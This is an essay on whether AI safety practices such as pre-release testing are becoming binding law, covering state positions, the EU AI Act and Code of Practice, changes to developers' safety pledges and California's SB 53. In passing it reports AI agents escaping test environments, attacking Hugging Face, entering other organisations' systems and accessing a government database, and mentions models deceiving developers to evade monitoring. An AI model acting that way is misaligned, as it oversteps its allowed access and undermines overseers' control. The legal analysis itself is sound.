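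The records of 2026 contain many silences that do not count as accepting a norm as law. When the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI on 12 February, 72 of its 193 members neither voted nor abstained. In September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI. The other speakers' silence does not show that they accepted anything about AI as law.

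Silence is even weaker evidence of acceptance when the practice would impose a duty on the silent state. Krzysztof Skubiszewski, another scholar cited in Wood's report, thought toleration was enough when other states claimed a freedom that placed no burden on the silent state. If the claim created a matching duty for that state, he required express consent or unequivocal acquiescence. A rule on outside testing would create such a duty, because it would oblige each government to regulate its developers.

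Gennady Danilenko, by contrast, suggested that every state has an interest in matters affecting the common interests of all mankind, so a state's failure to protest may imply acquiescence even if it is not directly involved. Advocates of a duty to prevent AI catastrophes could use this argument against governments that say nothing. But a common interest only gives a state a reason to speak, and its silence does not imply acquiescence if other states have made no legal claim for it to answer.

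Holdouts can also benefit from other states' silence. Michael Akehurst argued that if some states act in a certain way and the others acquiesce, a rule permitting the conduct comes into being. Suppose State A lets its developer release an untested model, and no government complains that this breaches international law. State A could later cite the lack of complaints as evidence that no testing duty existed. That evidence would be modest, for the reasons above, but about as good as any that advocates of a testing duty could draw from silence.

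On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had accessed a government health statistics database. This disclosure was not a protest, but Australia could make one by telling the US government that the United States had breached a duty to control its developers. The US government would then have good reason to reply, because the claim would be specific, legal and addressed to it.

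### Texts that do not call for a protest

Silence about soft law is even weaker evidence that a state accepts a legal duty. When a declaration is expressly voluntary, a state that ignores it has failed to dispute that the practice is voluntary, which is the opposite of accepting a legal duty. Charney, whom Wood also cites, argued that a state acquiesces only if it knows that others will take its failure to object as acceptance. Foreign ministries don't expect their silence about a summit communiqué to be taken that way. Akehurst argued that, even for legal claims, failing to protest against an abstract statement of the law matters less than failing to protest against a concrete act that harms the state.

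By the same reasoning, a refusal to sign is weak evidence of an objection. A state may stay out because a text goes too far, because it does not go far enough, or because of who else signed it. Other states cannot know which reason applies unless the state explains its decision, and diplomats have standard ways to do that.

The most common way for a state to put its reasons on record is the explanation of vote, a short speech that a delegate makes before or after a vote. The February vote on the scientific panel was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Ukraine explained it objected to one of the panel's members, a Russian expert on AI regulation. Without that explanation, a lawyer reading the record later might have counted Ukraine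 among the governments with doubts about the UN's work on AI.

If a body adopts a text without a vote, governments can make the same kind of speech, usually called an explanation of position. They can join the consensus but dissociate themselves from a paragraph. They can also add a disclaimer, as the United States has often done by telling UN committees that General Assembly resolutions do not create rights or obligations under international law. Such a disclaimer stops other states from citing the vote as proof of acceptance. But it is not an objection to the practice in the resolution, and a government that wants to be exempt from a future rule still has to say so separately.

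### What the United States has rejected

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The statement called in broad terms for AI to be open, safe and trustworthy, among other things, and did not ask any government to have models tested before release.

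That August, the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, as *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) recounts. It did this without a vote. A month later, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

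The American objection had become more detailed by February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection had not been transparent. "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," she said, adding that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to give orders. Lovelace was therefore objecting to who should study and discuss AI, and she said very little about how developers should behave.

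Eight days later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" and added that bureaucratic oversight and centralised control would hold back adoption, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, nevertheless endorsed the summit's closing declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary measures. The American delegation evidently saw no conflict between supporting the declaration and rejecting global governance, and the two positions were legally compatible.

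In June, American officials came closer to criticising safety rules themselves. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, introduced a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of partner countries in Washington. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. "Primarily" leaves room for some restriction, and he was recommending a policy to other governments, not denying a legal duty.

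Trump's order of the same month on voluntary government access to unreleased models is more specific. According to GCSP, it provides for up to 30 days' access and explicitly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order thus supports testing but opposes making it compulsory. It is not a protest, because it instructs American agencies and does not address other governments, but the United States could later cite it as evidence that it had long held this position.

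Trump and Kratsios repeated the position in New York in September. In his speech to the General Assembly on the 22nd, Trump mocked warnings about AI and asked the world to call the technology "superintelligence". The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He said the risks of AI were no reason to pause its development or to constrain it with new global structures.

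In the same speech he defended his own government's actions, saying that it had "engaged frontier labs on testing and evaluation of new model capabilities" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He also told the other members that Americans would legislate for themselves and that "[y]ou should do the same for your people" (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). He was probably not objecting to pre-release testing, since he offered it as evidence of his country's good conduct.

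### States that refused for other reasons

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for largely different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little about the threat to national security. Britain already had a public institute that tested frontier models. Its refusal, if it bears on safety testing at all, suggests that Britain wanted the summit to take the dangers more seriously.

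The list of signatories is even less informative for the strongest statement of 2026. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes three demands:

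1. Developers should introduce transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluations, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to experts and trusted evaluators.
3. UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

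The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Two days later, however, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, where it argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Its absence from the list therefore does not indicate that it opposed action on those risks.

The call does not show that a testing duty exists, either. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged binding measures, and governments do not usually ask for a rule they believe already binds everyone. Nobody claimed that a state which allowed an untested release was breaking international law, so the states that stayed out had nothing to protest. Their silence about the call does not mean they accepted it.

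A vote that November shows how easily a count can mislead. On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. TASS, the Russian state news agency, gives the draft's title as support for the functioning of the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and lists China, India and Brazil among those in favour. The text also says that states should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. A reader who saw only the text and the count could conclude that 57 countries opposed a scientific panel and human rights.

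Any of America's European allies that opposed the November text were almost certainly not rejecting the panel, since they had voted for its members in February. They presumably disliked something else in the text. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) quotes a Russian diplomat who says that Western resistance was clearest on technology sharing and development aid. The text also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations. Sputnik is Russian state media and the diplomat was defending his own draft, so his account of Western motives deserves some caution, but it is more plausible than the view that these states were rejecting the panel. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

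### What China has said

China has generally supported a role for the UN. Its own resolution on AI cooperation passed the General Assembly in July 2024 with the backing of 140 countries, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. It voted for the scientific panel in February 2026 and for the Russian draft in November.

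At the Security Council in September, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing position served certain major powers that were trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. He did not name the United States, but he probably meant it.

None of this makes China an objector to a safety practice, and China has not accepted one as international law either. Chinese officials talk mostly about who should take part in governing AI and who should have access to it. Chinese technical standards are moving towards tests for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP, but a government can adopt standards at home without accepting that it has a legal duty to other countries to follow them. China did not sign the September call, possibly because of its sponsors,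 wording or timing.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also deal with each other directly. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. He added that the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

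When President Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Each published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The texts are otherwise nearly identical. Both refer to exchanging views, and neither obliges either country to test a model or regulate a developer.

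The disagreement about the name is a small example of how diplomats avoid acquiescence. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new term, and China's foreign ministry did not contradict him. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said China "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". China's own documents kept using "artificial intelligence". Because China had responded, nobody could claim that it had adopted the term by staying silent. The United States and China could treat a safety practice the same way, discussing it at length without saying that the law requires it.

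In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is probably the clearest American statement in favour of pre-release testing in an international setting, but "best practices" is far from the language of legal duty.

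Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control. If both governments repeated this, followed it and came to treat it as an obligation to each other, it could become a custom between them. For now it is a political understanding that each side has described in its own words.

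The incident channel could also develop into something firmer, though it is not clear how much the two governments have agreed on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says both would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He gives the example of an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

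### Whether the American record is consistent

The table sorts the main refusals by what each state turned down.

| Date | State | What it did | What it turned down | Did it reject a safety practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | United States | Did not sign the Paris statement | A broad declaration, amid complaints about excessive regulation | No |
| February 2025 | Britain | Did not sign the Paris statement | A text it found vague and weak on security | No |
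| 12 February 2026 | United States | Voted against the panel's members | A UN role in AI governance | No |
| June 2026 | United States | Ordered a voluntary access scheme | Compulsory licensing and preclearance | Only its compulsory form |
| 21 September 2026 | United States, China, Britain, France | Did not join the leaders' call | Unclear from their absence | Unclear |
| 23 September 2026 | United States | Spoke at the Security Council | Global control of AI | No |
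| November 2026 | United States | Spoke at the APEC summit | Global regulation, and perhaps any restraint | Only on the widest reading |
| 24 November 2026 | 57 states | Voted against Russia's draft | Mainly technology sharing and aid, by Russia's account | No |

The American position is consistent if it means that each country should regulate AI for itself. The United States can then test models at home, sign the White House Accord with its developers and compare methods with China while rejecting a global regulator. The Accord is a domestic pledge that creates no duty towards other states, and the dialogue with China sets up no body with power over either country. Yeini's point about other objectors applies here too, since a state does not contradict itself by choosing to do something it denies having a duty to do.

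Trump's speech at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen makes this reading a little harder. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he said the United States opposed and would not allow any form of globalist regulation, or anything else that might control or restrain AI. Taken literally, this would rule out the internal controls in his own Accord and the limits on military AI he had discussed with Xi at the same gathering. An opponent could quote the speech to argue that the United States contradicts itself.

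The argument would probably fail. In the same speech, Trump said that the technology had some bad elements and that governments had to manage them carefully. A tribunal would probably read the sweeping sentence alongside that remark and a year of statements by Kratsios about *global* governance. American officials have also followed the narrower position in practice. But broad language like Trump's is risky in practice, because the more a government claims to reject, the easier it is for others to find an act that contradicts the claim.

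The United States has changed its position since 2024, however. In March of that year, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe AI proposed by the Biden administration with more than a hundred co-sponsors. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that innovation and regulation complemented each other, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The change matters politically but has very little legal effect on the United States, because the resolution did not declare that states had a duty to regulate AI, and a government can abandon a policy that it never accepted as law.

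### Whether any state is a persistent objector

No state currently looks like a persistent objector to an AI safety norm. The United States comes closest, and in some respects its record is a model for other states that want to object. It has stated its position openly, at the highest level, in the bodies where other states would look for it, and has repeated it at least five times in fourteen months. It also seems to have started before any customary duty on AI safety formed, so its objections would not be too late.

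But a persistent objector is exempt from a rule of customary international law, and the "global governance" that the United States has objected to is not such a rule. The term refers to institutions and agreements that some governments would like to create. No custom is forming that would oblige a state to join an AI regulator, and the United States can stay out of a new treaty body by not joining it. American officials have mostly favoured the practices that might one day become custom, such as testing models before release or reporting incidents, provided that governments keep them voluntary or regulate them at home.

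If a duty to have frontier models tested emerged and the United States claimed to be exempt, its lawyers would cite the Security Council speeches and the 2026 order against mandatory licensing. Other governments would reply that the speeches concerned international bodies, that the order concerned American law, and that the United States had promoted pre-release testing to China as a best practice. The other governments would have the better case, because the United States would have to prove that it had clearly objected to the duty itself.

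The United States could correct this in one sentence at the next UN debate, by saying that it does not accept that international law requires states to have AI models tested and that it will not be bound by any such rule if one develops. But this would draw attention to a possible rule that hardly anyone is yet proposing as law, and it might embarrass a government that wants credit for its testing programme. A legal adviser could reasonably prefer to wait until another government claims that the duty exists, though the adviser would then have to notice the claim in time to object.

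Russia's UN ambassador has said that Russia sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI, according to the same TASS report. This is more direct than anything the United States has said about testing, because it rejects limits on the technology's use rather than only objecting to who would set them. However, it concerns a different norm from those that apply to frontier developers, and saying that a rule is unnecessary is not the same as refusing to be bound by it.

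Governments will soon have more occasions to state their positions on AI safety norms. The European Commission is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk. If a widely supported text ever says that states already have a duty to have models tested, a government that disagrees should object at once, because the circumstances would call for a reaction.

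## What happens when a developer refuses a code or drops a pledge

Refusing a code and dropping a pledge both leave a developer freer than its peers, but they differ in which legal obligations remain. Meta refused the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 and still has to obey the AI Act. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew part of its promise to pause development, and no statute required it to pause.

### What a signature is worth

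The AI Act creates the duties, and the Code describes one way to meet them. A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, normally has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission, a provider whose model poses systemic risk also has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, but can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests.

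Eight days after the Code came out, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that explain how signing it benefits a company. The Commission concentrates on checking that signatories follow the Code. It also promises them "increased trust" and may reduce a company's fine because of Code commitments it has put into practice. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* traces the possible reduction to the Act itself, under which the Commission considers such commitments when it sets a fine.

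A reduction in fines for signing the code could save a developer a lot of money, since a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Nobody knows yet how large the reduction would be, because the Commission has not announced a fine against any model provider.

Signing the Code gives a company good evidence that it complies, but not a legal presumption that it does. UGGC Avocats, a law firm, wrote in July 2025 that a signature should create that presumption, but the Commission's guidelines reserve it for companies that follow harmonised standards, the official technical standards meant to replace the Code eventually. If a company followed such a standard, the Commission would have to show why it had still fallen short.

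A company that doesn't sign the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. For example, if the Code calls for an outside evaluator and the company uses an internal team, it would have to explain why the internal team is as effective. The company may also receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

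According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, non-signers submit these reports through a confidential platform, which signatories also use for their own frameworks and model reports. The public therefore cannot tell whether Meta has filed a report or what it has told the AI Office.

Lawyers at William Fry warned in 2025 that the Code would shield signatories while exposing everyone else to immediate legal risk, as Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reported. Signatories did have an advantage in the first year, because the Commission promised to treat those that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. But the Commission could not enforce the rules against anyone until 2 August 2026, so the immediate risk to non-signatories was smaller than the lawyers suggested. The good-faith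 period has ended, and signatories' remaining advantages are lighter scrutiny, a possible reduction in fines and a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office chairs discussions of how to apply the Code.

The Commission could further reduce the value of refusing a code by using its power to approve the code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It is unclear what this would mean for a company that had never signed.

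### Full signatories, xAI and Meta

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Large developers missing from the list include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

Some developers criticized the Code even as they agreed to sign all or part of it. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign, but said it was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI said in a post the same month that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

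Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in a statement that UGGC Avocats reproduces. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

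| | Full signatories | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by the AI Act? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it can show compliance on safety | By following the Code | By following the Code | By its own measures, which it must justify |
| How it can show compliance on transparency and copyright | By following the Code | By its own measures, which it must justify | By its own measures, which it must justify |
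| Could Code commitments reduce a fine? | Yes | Presumably only on safety | Not as a signatory |
| Main complaint | Varies; Google feared slower development | Harm to innovation, copyright overreach | Legal uncertainty, measures beyond the Act |

The European Commission contradicts Kaplan, saying that the Code imposes no obligations and does not exceed the scope of the Act. Kaplan seems closer to the truth about outside evaluators, because the Code generally calls for them and the text of the Act does not. The Commission can correctly reply that signing is voluntary, which is why Meta could decline.

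But declining the voluntary Code may not have protected Meta from outside evaluation. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act itself requires the developer of a very capable model to have external experts test it, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She may have been speaking loosely. If she was describing how the Commission now interprets the Act, then the Commission treats a practice from the Code as a legal requirement, which would apply to Meta too. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

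It has become harder to argue that the Act's strictest duties don't cover Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported the company's claim that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude. Those duties apply to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so Meta could not easily make that claim to customers and then tell the AI Office that the model poses no systemic risk.

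Meta still cooperates with regulators when it chooses to. On 24 November 2026, just after Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, the country's data protection regulator announced that the company had accepted a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme (ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026)). Six days later, the European Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the agent's coming release in the EU, according to Κωστάκη's *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (2026). The British scheme concerns personal data in one product and does not involve testing for dangerous capabilities, but it suggests that Meta objects more to the particular terms of the EU's Code than to voluntary oversight itself.

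### Where the first enforcement has fallen

The Commission can now demand information from a model provider, evaluate a model itself, order safety measures, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament beforehand that providers would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models from August 2026.

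The Commission sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lists the topics as outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission did not publish a full list of recipients, so Meta and xAI may also have received requests. By early December 2026, no proceedings against either company under these rules had become public.

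The Commission has instead questioned two companies that signed the full code, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the material insufficient and sent formal questions, as Constantin relays from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

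On 6 November the Commission sent both companies a second set of questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

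Some news reports prematurely called this an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic face proceedings despite having signed the full code, while Meta, which refused to sign, faces none that are publicly known. The difference probably has more to do with the incidents than with who signed. But Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta when she addressed the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic had described theirs publicly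 in some detail. If companies that disclose a lot face proceedings while quieter ones do not, developers may learn to disclose less. The Act requires all of them to report serious incidents, but the Commission can only enforce this if it can discover unreported ones.

The EU's AI Office had only 145 staff in July 2026, Soares reported, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more. Developers that don't sign the code take up more staff time, because the office has to assess their measures individually. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several organisations and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

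### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The Commission may also lack the legal power to impose penalties for the incidents of 2026. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test.

A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico. This interpretation is convenient for a regulator faced with runaway agents, but oddly, an accident would bring a company under rules for products on the market even if it had not started to sell the model.

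Bloomberg's sources describe a different argument, that the escapes could show that risk assessment failed during internal research. That argument seems stronger for a model that the company also sells in the EU, because the Act's duty to assess systemic risk covers risks from a model's development. It would not help much with an experimental model that the company never releases. Signatories and non-signatories could both rely on the exemption, so the outcome matters as much to Meta as to OpenAI.

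### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in their own promises

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. This commitment was the most demanding part of the first safety framework, and it applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says less than before about when it would stop, but promises more public disclosure overall, including a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

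Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, while the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but they had not done so to the extent that the strictest measures required.

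This reasoning is plausible, but a company that simply wanted to keep up would say the same thing. Telling the two apart partly depends on how Anthropic would know that it had a significant lead, which outsiders cannot check because they do not know what its rivals have yet to release. A company that has to slow down only if it decides it is well ahead has a strong incentive to decide that the race is close.

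The change had some precedent. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it said, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, and the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

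Outsiders can check the condition in OpenAI's clause more easily than the one in Anthropic's, because a release is public. However, the protection it guarantees depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's scored 8. If the rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 5, OpenAI would have to stay above 5. If the rival's safeguards were at 1, the comparison would in principle allow OpenAI to drop to 2, and only the condition on overall risk would prevent such a steep reduction.

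Both companies have signed the Code. Under its safety chapter, they should go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, so the Code does not restore the pledge that Anthropic withdrew.

### How one holdout can release everyone

A conditional pledge has the form "we will do this as long as others do". A developer that would never accept a burdensome restriction alone might accept it if the promise lapsed whenever its competitors refused to match it. But a single refusal can then cause other developers' pledges to lapse one after another.

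In a hypothetical group of seven developers, A to G, six have pledged to keep a costly safeguard, but each will drop it if too many of the others lack it. A tolerates no others without it, B tolerates one, C two, D three, E four and F five. G, which never made a pledge, releases a powerful model without the safeguard.

G is now the one holdout, which is more than A tolerates, so A drops the safeguard. That makes two holdouts, which is more than B tolerates, so B drops it too. C leaves once there are three, and so on through F. Only A was responding to G alone. F would have tolerated five holdouts but faced six.

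If B had tolerated two holdouts instead of one, it would have stayed when A left. C, D, E and F could also accept two holdouts, so five of the six pledges would have survived. A small difference in one company's policy can therefore decide whether the practice lasts. Real pledges are too vague for anyone to do this calculation in advance. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many rivals would have to defect to trigger its clause, and a rival may not know that its own release would do so.

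The usual justification for such clauses is that once one dangerous model is available, another adds little risk. This argument makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from G's model, A's refusal to provide them protects fewer people than before, though it may still make the weapon harder to build.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because each developer's models can escape separately. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous escape is 1% for a developer without the safeguard and 0.1% for a developer with it, and that these events are independent. If G alone lacks the safeguard, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1.6%. If the other six drop it too, the chance rises to about 6.8%. The numbers are made up, but the example illustrates why G's recklessness is a poor reason for the others to relax control over their own agents.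 The incidents the Commission is asking about were accidents of this kind.

A better conditional pledge would therefore distinguish the two dangers. It might allow a developer to relax its filters on information that a rival's model already gives out, but require it to keep its test environments secure whatever the rival does. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could lead to the same result if the company applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

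### Whether refusal lowers the standard for others

On one view, Meta's refusal matters little because the company is adopting the same practices anyway. In a safety framework published five months before it rejected the Code, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. It has since added detail to the framework and signed the White House Accord. It also outscored xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's index.

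xAI's documents show how little a signature can guarantee. Its framework of August 2025 set a limit on dishonesty, measured by a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. This threshold is measurable but very lenient. The company had released its Grok 4 model that July and published the model card only in late August. It was not necessarily late under the Act, because models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

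The Code so far offers little support for the opposite view, that every refusal makes the next one easier. Meta announced its refusal before several of the largest developers signed, and the Commission's list of signatories still includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, although any of them may withdraw at any time. They had little reason to follow Meta, which must still do most of the same work under the Act and may face more questions.

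No such law backed the pledges to pause, and they have fared worse. A developer that keeps training while a rival pauses gains months of progress, and no regulator asks it for a gap analysis. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the index. These reversals support the second view, but Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not explain them. The other three companies signed the Code in full, and the competition that some of the companies cite would have existed even if Meta had signed too.

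The four developers have therefore converged, both because Meta has come closer to its peers in what it publishes and because all four have moved away from promising to stop unilaterally. Signatories could still move away from outside testing in Europe too. If the AI Office accepts internal tests from Meta while signatories take on the extra work of bringing in outside evaluators, the signatories will have a good reason to ask for the same treatment or withdraw from the Code.

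## How domestic law can hold a developer to a practice it rejected

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no statute required the company to keep it. But a developer that rejects a safety practice such as outside testing may still be held to it. American states have made some practices compulsory. Even without a statute, a court can find a developer negligent for skipping a practice, read the practice into a contract that never mentions it, or hold the company to what it told the public. Rejecting a practice in advance reliably helps a developer only against contract claims.

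### State laws that turned practices into duties

California's SB 53 built on existing industry practice. In the Act's opening findings, the legislature called safety frameworks an "industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It said reporting had to become mandatory because some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

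The Act applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved
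- send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months

A system card can serve as the report on a new model, so developers that already published good ones had little to change.

California requires all frontier developers, large or not, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are not known to have hurt anyone, so their escape would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Much of what developers disclosed voluntarily in 2026 may therefore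 fall outside the duty to report.

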